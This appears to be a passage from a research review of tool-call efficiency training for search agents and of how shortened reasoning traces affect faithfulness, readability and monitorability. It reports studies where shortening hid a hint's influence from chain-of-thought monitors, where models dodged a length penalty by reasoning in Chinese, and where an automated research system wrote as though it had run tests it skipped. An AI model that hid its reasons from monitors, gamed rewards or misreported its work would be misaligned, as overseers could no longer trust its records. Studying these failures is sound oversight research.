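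### A budget fixed before training

Ye and colleagues designed CARE-PO to keep its standard fixed as the agent changes during training. They start with successful trajectories from a public dataset. A judge model picks out the essential steps in each trajectory and lists the evidence those steps require. The number of essential steps becomes the question's reference budget. A second prompt checks the budget, and the method discards questions whose original trajectories leave little to cut. The 300 training questions have budgets of three to five calls, while the original trajectories used seven to twelve.

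The cost of an attempt is

u = (S + D)/B + (1 − C)

where S is the number of calls, D is the number that exactly repeat an earlier call, B is the budget, and C is the share of the listed evidence that the agent found. A repeated call therefore costs twice as much as any other. Missing all the evidence costs as much as spending one whole budget.

The reward is

V × [1 + 0.5 tanh(γ(1 − u))]

where V is 1 for a correct answer. The expression in brackets is the efficiency factor. It equals 1 when u = 1, and always stays between 0.5 and 1.5. The steepness γ is 1.5 at the frugal setting, 1 when the prompt specifies no setting, and 0.67 at the generous setting. A short instruction in the prompt selects the setting, so the same model learns all three.

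These are the efficiency factors for a question with a budget of four calls:

| Attempt | Cost u | Frugal | No setting | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 calls, all evidence found | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| 4 calls, all evidence found | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 calls, all evidence found | 2 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 8 calls, 3 of them repeats, all evidence found | 2.75 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
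| No calls, no evidence found | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row shows the main difference from OTC-PO. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer that used the full budget, and it does not lower the reward for later attempts that search.

For a wrong answer, V is at most 0.3 times the share of the evidence found. A wrong answer can therefore earn no more than 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45. A correct answer always earns more than 0.5, so making fewer calls cannot make up for a wrong answer.

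A fixed budget has a drawback too, because it ignores what the model already knows. Wang, Qian and colleagues assume that this affects how many calls a question requires. CARE-PO uses the same budget for models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, though the largest probably remembers more facts. Models are still rewarded for using less than the budget, since the factor keeps rising as they make fewer calls. By the end of training, the 9-billion-parameter model averaged 2.9 calls in correct attempts at questions with a budget of five.

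### Results on GAIA

Each cell gives accuracy and calls per question on 165 GAIA questions, averaged over three runs. The limit was 20 calls.

| Model | Untrained | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, frugal | CARE-PO, generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5%, 8.27 | 28.1%, 4.14 | 31.9%, 5.01 | 31.9%, 7.60 |
| 9B | 40.2%, 8.26 | 40.6%, 5.01 | 39.8%, 3.42 | 43.8%, 4.44 |
| 27B | 51.3%, 10.66 | 52.1%, 5.57 | 57.4%, 5.20 | 54.7%, 6.12 |

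"Untrained" means without this additional training. In five of the six CARE-PO results, the model was more accurate and made fewer calls than the original. The sixth, the 9-billion-parameter model at the frugal setting, made 59% fewer calls with almost no change in accuracy. The context it processed fell by about two thirds, compared with about half under OTC-PO. The largest gain in accuracy, 6.1 points, is about ten questions.

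Instructions alone were much less effective. Adding the frugal instruction to the original 9-billion-parameter model reduced its calls only to 7.01 and lowered its accuracy to 37.0%. Stating a budget in the prompt lowered accuracy to 35.4% and slightly increased the number of calls.

Of the total reduction in calls, 58.5% came from having fewer attempts that hit the limit of 20 calls. The original 9-billion-parameter model hit the limit in 15.6% of its attempts, and nearly all of these ended in a wrong answer. After training, the model in the frugal setting hit it in 1.4%. Averaged over all questions, the calls made in such attempts fell from 3.11 to 0.28 per question.

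Many of these attempts ended in a loop of near-identical calls. Attempts with such loops, whether or not they hit the limit, account for a third of the total reduction. A simple program that stopped an agent after three near-identical calls might achieve much of that third without any training, but none of the methods that Ye and colleagues compared stops agents this way.

The agent also made fewer calls on questions it could already answer. Calls fell by 57.5% on the 37 questions that the original model and the frugal setting both answered correctly in all three runs.

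### Necessary calls that disappeared

The judge model that had identified redundant calls on GAIA also labelled the calls that training removed. At the frugal setting of the 9-billion-parameter model, 58% of the reduction came from repeated calls, 20% from calls that added nothing new, and 21% from calls the judge labelled necessary.

The 21% of removed calls that the judge labelled necessary amount to nearly a third of the original model's necessary calls. The original model made 8.26 calls per question, and the judge labelled 39% of them necessary, or about 3.2. Training removed 4.84 calls per question, 21% of which is about one. Since accuracy hardly changed, the agent may have replaced some of the necessary calls with better searches or with facts it remembered. The judge may also have labelled too many calls necessary.

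The evidence term in the cost formula was meant to prevent savings of this kind. When Ye and colleagues removed it, accuracy stayed about the same (39.6%) and calls rose from 3.42 to 4.00. All of the increase occurred in wrong attempts, so the term seems to shorten failed attempts, and this experiment provides no evidence that it protects necessary calls.

On simpler questions, making fewer calls did reduce accuracy. Ye and colleagues tested the agents on 2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle, a small set of two-hop questions. The 9-billion-parameter model became less accurate on all four, at both settings. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.4% at the generous setting and to 63.2% at the frugal one. On Bamboogle, it averaged only half a call per question at the frugal setting. At this size, OTC-PO balanced accuracy and calls better than CARE-PO on all four sets.

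Ye and colleagues explain that an agent answering two-hop questions can drop few calls before it starts to drop necessary ones. The choice of training questions may have made this worse. Every original trajectory used at least twice as many calls as the budget, so the agent never trained on questions where nearly every call was needed.

The other two sizes did better on accuracy. At 27 billion parameters, it did not change significantly on any of the four sets. At 4 billion, it did not fall significantly at either setting, and it rose on three sets at the generous setting. The 9-billion-parameter model had cut its calls the most, to 23% of the original number at the frugal setting, compared with 35% for the 27-billion model and 48% for the 4-billion model.

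*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) also finds that the possible saving depends on the model. Its method penalizes tool use according to a question's difficulty, and it saved less with 3-billion-parameter models than with 7-billion-parameter ones. The paper attributes this to smaller models making fewer redundant calls to begin with.

### Collapse to zero calls

In Ye and colleagues' tests, OTC-PO eventually taught the 27-billion-parameter model to stop using tools almost entirely, and its calls fell to 0.01 per attempt after 300 training steps. The OTC-PO results for this size in the GAIA table come from a version saved before that collapse. Even that version made too few calls on simpler questions, since its accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA was 66.8%, compared with about 80% for the original model.

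When a model stops searching altogether, GRPO makes the collapse hard to reverse because it learns only from differences between attempts at the same question. If every attempt in a group answers without searching, GRPO has no attempt with a search to compare them with, so it can't learn that searching would have helped. Training also reinforces the guesses that turn out to be right.

CARE-PO counters this by adding the original successful trajectory to each group. If all the agent's attempts fail without searching, the added trajectory raises the group's average reward, so those attempts receive a negative advantage. Training can also make the added trajectory more likely, but never less likely. In the last fifth of training, the 27-billion-parameter model made no calls in only 0.3% of its attempts. In a longer run of 1,000 steps, the number of calls under CARE-PO levelled off at about three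 per attempt, while OTC-PO collapsed again and its success rate fell.

This is good evidence that the collapse can happen, but weaker evidence that the choice of reward alone causes it. Ye and colleagues' own implementation of OTC-PO did not collapse at 4 or 9 billion parameters. The 27-billion-parameter runs used a higher learning rate, which can itself make training unstable. Wang, Qian and colleagues reported that OTC-PO substantially delayed the collapse they saw in ordinary GRPO training, although their largest model had only 7 billion parameters.

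*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a less extreme version of the problem. The three methods it compares with its own, including GRPO and PPO, could cut tool use further, but their accuracy was lower or less stable, especially on medium and hard questions.

Another precaution is to let the agent learn to solve the task before it learns to make fewer calls. Tang and colleagues do this in SAAS by adding penalties only after accuracy stops improving. In *Act Wisely*, Yan and colleagues (2026) separate the goals of accuracy and fewer calls when training a model that works with images and text. They report far fewer tool calls and higher accuracy.

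## What redundancy and its removal mean for faithfulness and readability

Models that write less and agents that make fewer calls leave shorter records. Whether that is a loss depends on what people use the records for. A step may affect the answer, show how the model reached it, or help a person check it. Removal tests measure only whether the step affects the answer, and a step can easily have one of these three properties without the others.

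| Step | Does the answer need it? | Does it reflect the computation? | Does it help a reader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model recounts by another method, gets 60 again, and would have changed its answer otherwise | No | Yes | Yes, two methods agree |
| The model writes a correct recount but ignores it | No | No | No, it gives false assurance |
| Text that means nothing to a reader makes a correct answer more likely | Yes | Its wording does not | No |
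| The model takes its answer from a hint and writes an independent argument for it | No | No | It persuades but misleads |
| An agent requests a page that fails to load | No | Yes, as a record of an action | Yes, for someone checking the search |

Some reasoning text is useful but meaningless to a reader. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites experiments in which models reached correct answers through such text. The two recounts are harder to tell apart, because their wording may be identical and both count as redundant under a deletion test.

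### Real checks and decorative ones

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that can separate the two recounts. The test slightly changes the numbers in a step, makes the model answer immediately afterwards, and measures how much the probability of its original answer changes. This is done once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed too. The step's score is the average size of the two changes in probability.

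Suppose that changing the recount lowers the probability of the answer 60 from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.60 to 0.20 when they are not. The score is (0.02 + 0.40)/2 = 0.21. The answer did not need the recount, but the model relies on it when the earlier work is unreliable, as it should with a real check. If the model ignores the recount, both changes in probability are close to zero, and Zhao and colleagues call the step decorative.

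With a cutoff of 0.005, nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote on the MATH problems were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these were intermediate calculations, but some were correct self-checks.

These shares probably overstate how much of the text has no effect on the answer. In this test, the model has to answer right after the step, so a plan can score close to zero if the calculation it leads to comes later. Bogdan and colleagues found the same difference between forced answers and resampling.

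### Changing a step inside the model

A model that reads an edited step may react to the contradiction between the edit and the surrounding text. Activation patching avoids this by changing the model's activations where it wrote the step and leaving the text alone.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used lookup problems about invented names. For example, a prompt might contain these facts:

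- The friend of Bol is Dax.
- The teacher of Dax is Mip.
- The teacher of Fep is Zun.

A model is asked for the teacher of Bol's friend. It writes the friend's name, Dax, as its first step and then answers Mip, Dax's teacher. In a second run, the prompt says that Bol's friend is Fep, so the model writes Fep instead. The experimenters copy the activations from "Fep" in the second run to the position of "Dax" in the first. If the model now answers Zun, Fep's teacher, it used the content of the written step to produce its answer.

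The problems required two to six lookups. Patching a step switched Qwen3-4B to the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with about 11% for patching a random position. Patching a step switched the smaller Qwen3-1.7B in 54.8% of cases overall, falling from 68.4% on two-lookup problems to 29.7% on six-lookup ones. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane edited the written name instead, the answer switched in 88.2% of cases for the larger model and 67.6% for the smaller one. They conclude that text editing overstates how often a model uses the steps it writes.

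The information in the remaining 23% of the larger model's steps is not redundant, since solving these problems requires every intermediate name. But the model may have obtained the name directly from the facts in the prompt and not used the step it wrote. Some patches may also have failed. Even patching the underlying fact in the prompt switched the answer only 83% of the time, so patching the written steps achieved about 93% of the possible effect (the paper gives 96%).

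Patching may also understate the model's use of a step. It replaces the activations at only one layer, so later tokens can still get the original name from lower layers, whereas a text edit removes the name completely. The true share may therefore lie between the patching and editing figures. The sample also excludes runs without a correct answer in the required format, which leaves 224 of 250 runs for the larger model and 120 of 250 for the smaller one.

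Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, studied the opposite situation, where a model does not need the chain to reach its answer. They used only questions that the model answers the same way with and without written reasoning. They broke down its activations into features, or concepts, and removed those that were active in both cases. This lowered the probability of the answer much more than removing other active concepts at random. A chain can therefore be entirely redundant and still involve the concepts behind the answer. But the important concepts did not always appear in the text, so a reader could not have identified them all from the chain.

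### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

Scalena and colleagues forced the model to answer in order to locate a commitment boundary, the point where its answer becomes fixed. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar point in the model's activations. After each step, they converted the activations into word probabilities and counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. They compared this with whether the text so far contained the answer.

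Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the two agreed on 61.9% of steps. Li and colleagues sorted about 168,000 mismatches into five overlapping types and classed 58.0% of these mismatches as "confabulated", meaning that the model kept writing while the internal signal barely changed. The paper's description of this category may also cover steps where the signal stayed low even though the text had already mentioned the answer.

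One supporting result is that the committed answer never changed during a confabulated step, but this follows almost directly from the definition. Two interventions provide better evidence:

- Replacing the text of purely confabulated steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps did more damage.
- Cutting the chain at a confabulated step gave an accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. Confabulated steps may come later on average, though, in which case cutting there would keep more of the reasoning.

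These steps were hard to recognise by reading. Three judge models that saw only the text agreed with one another fairly well, but they assigned 82% of the cases they inspected to a different type of mismatch. This is another reason to be careful with redundancy labels from judge models.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how a step's influence depends on its position. They inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and measured the model's margin, which is how strongly it prefers the correct answer to the best alternative. The score is

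100 × (original margin − margin after the error) / |original margin|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. If it rises from 2 to 3, the score is −50, which means the model was more confident with the faulty chain.

Influence peaked 70% to 85% of the way through the chain and then declined. On GSM8K, the peak was at step 5 of 6, so the decline covers a single step. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that later steps tend to have more influence, which suggests that the decline is confined to the end of the chain. The experiment used three older models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and its chains were far shorter than those of current reasoning models.

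One of these models, Gemma 2 9B, answered 99% of the questions in a set of logic problems correctly but had an average score of −52.5. Its written reasoning was also correct, but seems to have made the correct answers less likely. Accuracy is therefore a poor indicator of whether a model relies on its written reasoning.

If reasoning steps have less influence on the answer once it is settled, that is evidence that the later steps are redundant, but it doesn't by itself make them false. For example, a model that writes "this confirms 60" after a real check has reported the check accurately. The text is misleading when it presents a settled question as open, or when a reader takes the last argument as the reason for the answer.

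### A pruned trace is an explanation

A finished trace records, in order, what the model wrote or what the agent did. When a program deletes steps from it, the remaining steps are enough to reach the answer, but they were selected after the answer was known. The pruned trace may well be easier to follow, but it is no longer a record of what happened.

The rewritten trajectory in WebClipper's Nobel Prize example, which leaves out the visit to the wrong year's page, is reasonable as training data but would be false as a log.

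*Abstract What Varies, Reuse Longer Patterns* (2026) presents a method for compressing chains of thought and warns that shortened reasoning can be harder to audit. It recommends keeping the original wherever people may need to audit it.

Summaries raise the same issue. *Accordion-Thinking* (2026) trains a model to summarise each block of its reasoning and describes the summaries as a concise and faithful substitute. Two people checked 20 summaries and found one that left out critical information. Because the sample was so small, the true share of incomplete summaries could be as high as 25%. The check also compared each summary only with the text it replaced, so it does not show whether the summary or the original text reflected the model's computation.

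An operator can sometimes save computation and still keep the original text. A system such as AgentDiet saves tokens by shortening the text that the agent rereads, and the operator can store the full version elsewhere. This isn't possible with a model trained to be brief, because it never writes the steps it leaves out.

### Reasoning less or writing less

*ExpThink* (2026) reports that its training shortened reasoning chains from an average of 218 steps to 81 while accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%. Words such as "wait", "but" and "however" appeared 78.8% less often, while the number of steps fell by 63.1%, so each step contained about 43% fewer of these words on average. The paper concludes that the training mainly removed unnecessary hedging and backtracking. *ConPress* (2026) reports that its training shortened the checking after a solution more than the work leading up to it.

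Neither result shows whether the model stopped checking or still does some of the checks internally without writing them down. Accuracy could stay the same in both cases, so it is not enough to tell them apart.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested the effect on oversight more directly. They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using three kinds of pressure on length:

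- ThinkPrune cuts off each attempt at a fixed limit and rewards it only if the answer is correct.
- L1 states a target length in the prompt and penalises any deviation from it.
- A group length penalty compares each attempt with others at the same problem and favours the shorter ones.

They tested L1 at three target lengths, which made 15 combinations of model and training in all.

They measure faithfulness by whether a chain helps an observer predict the model's behaviour. The observers are other language models, which read the model's answer to one case, such as whether a patient has diabetes, and predict its answer to a similar case, with and without the chain from the first case. If the chain raises their accuracy from 70% to 80%, it adds 10 of the 30 percentage points available and scores 33%.

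This score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations, but the size of the cut in length did not determine the result:

| Model | Training | Reduction in length | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | L1 | About 70% | 38.4% → about 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | Group length penalty | 75% | 32.7% → 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Group length penalty | 65% | 29.8% → 33.1% |

Most of the loss came from the models' answers becoming less consistent. Before training, Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient whose glucose level was in the diabetic range and no for almost everyone else, and its chain named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training at the medium target, it answered yes for 91% of samples in the diabetic range, about half in the prediabetic range and a quarter in the normal range. The chain still named glucose, but the answers no longer followed it reliably, which a longer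 explanation would not have fixed. The score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured monitorability, or whether a monitor reading only the chain can tell that something in the prompt changed the model's answer. They added information about a user's opinions to some questions, and they added a sentence such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer" to medical questions where A was wrong. They scored the monitor from 0 to 1 based on how well it spotted real influence and avoided false alarms.

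For user opinions, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below the original, even when its chains were 70% shorter. A chain needs only one sentence to mention the user's politics. For the medical hints, most losses were 0.1 or less, but at L1's shortest target (512 tokens), all three models lost more than 0.2, with Qwen3-4B falling from 0.87 to 0.62.

Shortening hid the hint's influence in two ways. The monitor judged that Qwen3-8B had ignored the hint in 40% of responses that followed it, up from 6% before shortening. Qwen3-4B mentioned the hint but presented it as agreeing with a clinical argument in 37% of responses, up from 11%. In these cases, shortening removed or reworded the sentence that gave the reason for the answer. A deletion test could easily have classed that sentence as redundant, because the hint was still in the prompt and deleting the sentence would not have changed the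 answer.

The drop in monitorability depended more on how much training had shortened a model's usual chain than on its final length. Olmo3-7B at the shortest target wrote longer chains than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 on monitorability compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. Setting the same minimum chain length for every model would therefore be a poor safeguard.

Two earlier studies that Lewis-Lim and colleagues review also had conflicting results. One found that a word-count penalty had no consistent effect on monitorability, although models learned to get around the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. The other found that a length penalty reduced monitorability in simple artificial tasks. The effect seems to depend on the type of penalty, the model and what the monitor is meant to detect.

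### Rewarding supported steps

Developers can also reward the quality of individual steps, as *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng et al., 2026) does for small models that answer questions about a supplied text. The paper calls a step faithful if the text supports it, whether or not it reflects the model's computation, so a faithful step in this sense can play no part in the answer.

Their method, FaithRL, uses a checking model to look for the first unsupported sentence in a chain. The model being trained then tries again from just before that sentence, so training can compare the two continuations. If the final answer is correct, each supported sentence gets a reward of 1 and each unsupported one gets −1. This reward could encourage padding with safe but useless sentences, as HiPRAG's bonus could, and the method includes a penalty based on information gain to discourage gaming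 the reward.

On average across five sets of questions, FaithRL raised the share of supported answers from 66.2% to 79.8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The model's answer score, which measures word overlap with the reference, rose from 44.9 to 62.3. GRPO with an outcome reward raised the share to 77.3% but lowered the answer score to 38.7. Nie and colleagues also report that an outcome reward made unsupported reasoning steps more common.

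Measurements that Nie and colleagues took before training show that pruning a model's reasoning can make the model look much more reliable without changing it. On one set of news questions, only 6% of the model's chains had no unsupported sentences. When the researchers kept only the steps most relevant to the answer, 39% had none. Part of this increase is automatic, since a shorter text has fewer places for an error.

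Errors in the deleted steps may still matter. GPT-5.2 wrote new questions based on unsupported statements from chains that ended in a correct answer, and the model got 59% of the attempts wrong. This figure overstates the typical risk, because Nie and colleagues generated five questions per case and kept the one with the most errors.

### What people get from full and shortened traces

Readers are poor at judging which steps mattered to the model. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked 80 people with university degrees to read reasoning about grade-school mathematics. Each question marked one sentence and four earlier ones, and participants had to choose which of the four, if removed, would make the model write something different. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

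In one example, the marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters". The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not the sentence that gave the length of the sprints. A reader would reasonably call the remark filler, but removing it changed how the model started the next sentence. The experiment tested only that next sentence, so without the remark the model might still have stated the sprint length a little later and reached the same answer. The experiment shows that people misjudge which sentences affect the next one, but they may be better at judging which steps the answer needs.

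Palod and colleagues compared full and shortened traces directly. They gave five groups of 25 people eight difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong, and asked whether each answer was correct. The table leaves out one group, which saw only arguments in favour of the answer.

| What people saw with the answer | Correct judgments (%) | Correct answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
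|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 53.8 | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2 | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| Full trace | 60.4 | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4 | 67.7 | 46.9 |

According to the abstract, traces make people accept answers more often, whether or not the answers are correct. In the figures, however, people accepted wrong answers equally often with the full trace and with no explanation. The full trace did help them recognise correct answers. The summary helped less with correct answers and may have helped slightly with wrong ones.

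Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the seven-point advantage of seeing arguments on both sides could be due to chance. The results do not establish whether a full trace or a summary is better.

Hiding steps is an alternative to deleting them. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) grouped the steps of a trace under short summaries that a reader could open to see the original text. In a test with 18 people, participants described the model's strategy better with two versions of this display than with plain text, scoring a median of 1.5 points out of 2 compared with 1. One participant compared the plain trace to "a book without chapters". The display did not save a significant amount of time, and people noticed redundant steps about equally often in all versions. They could also see from the display how much of the trace was checking, which a pruned trace would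 have hidden. In two of the three examples, checking made up 65% and 88% of the steps.

### What an auditor needs from a search agent

A search agent's trajectory is a more reliable record than a chain of thought in one respect. Ordinary software carries out the calls, so the log shows which queries the agent sent and what came back, regardless of what the model writes about them. But the log doesn't show which results the agent relied on for each claim.

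Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that research agents should, as they work, link each claim to the passage that supports it and any passage that contradicts it. They propose judging agents by how many claims have such links, whether the passages really support the claims, whether conflicts are visible, and how much effort a check takes. They also note that existing methods of compressing a trajectory keep what the agent needs for its next step, which may not include what a reader needs to verify the previous one.

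*STAMP* (2026) builds part of such a record for training by tracing each document the agent cites back to the call that first returned it. In the film example, the director's name would trace back to call 1 and the birthplace to call 4. In the paper's data, 83.5% of the steps in correct runs produced no evidence, consistent with the counts of new evidence on BrowseComp-Plus. First appearance is only a guide to what the agent used, though. The agent may have taken the name from the second copy, and a bridge document that suggested the next query would receive no credit unless the agent cited it.

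An auditor may need the calls that produced no evidence. If the agent reports that it found no sign of a second birthplace in any source, the only support for this statement is the searches that returned nothing, and a method that keeps only calls with new evidence would delete them all. The record of the page that failed to load matters too, because it shows that the agent never saw that source.

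Repeated searches can reveal selective reporting. An agent might reword a query six times, find five pages that name one city and a sixth that names another, and then answer with the second city. The sixth page alone is a minimal set for that answer, and any removal test that checks only whether the answer stays the same would classify the five contradicting pages as redundant. An auditor with the full log would see the conflict at once.

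Experiments can go unreported in the same way. Rasheed and colleagues describe an automated research system that planned to test several settings of a validation method, tested only one, and wrote as though it had tested them all. Readers can detect this only from the record of what the system ran.

A useful compromise is to shorten the agent's working text selectively. *FALCA* (2026) describes a search agent with a component that tries to disprove each candidate answer. When the component disproves a candidate, the candidate disappears from the working text but the contradicting evidence stays. This shortens the text less than deleting both would, but the agent is less likely to return to the rejected candidate, and a reader can see why it was rejected.

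There is little direct evidence on how removing steps affects oversight of search agents. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane put every fact in the prompt, so their results do not show whether an agent relies on the web pages it cites. Lewis-Lim and colleagues delivered some of the user's opinions through tool results, but they did not test complex agent tasks, and their training shortened reasoning, not searches. No published experiments seem to test whether penalties for tool calls make an agent harder to monitor.

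No one seems to have compared how well people check an agent's answer when they see the full trajectory and when they see a pruned one. The experiment would need trajectories with known faults in the steps that pruning removes, such as the agent ignoring a page that contradicts its answer. Without such faults, people would probably do well with the pruned version simply because it is shorter.
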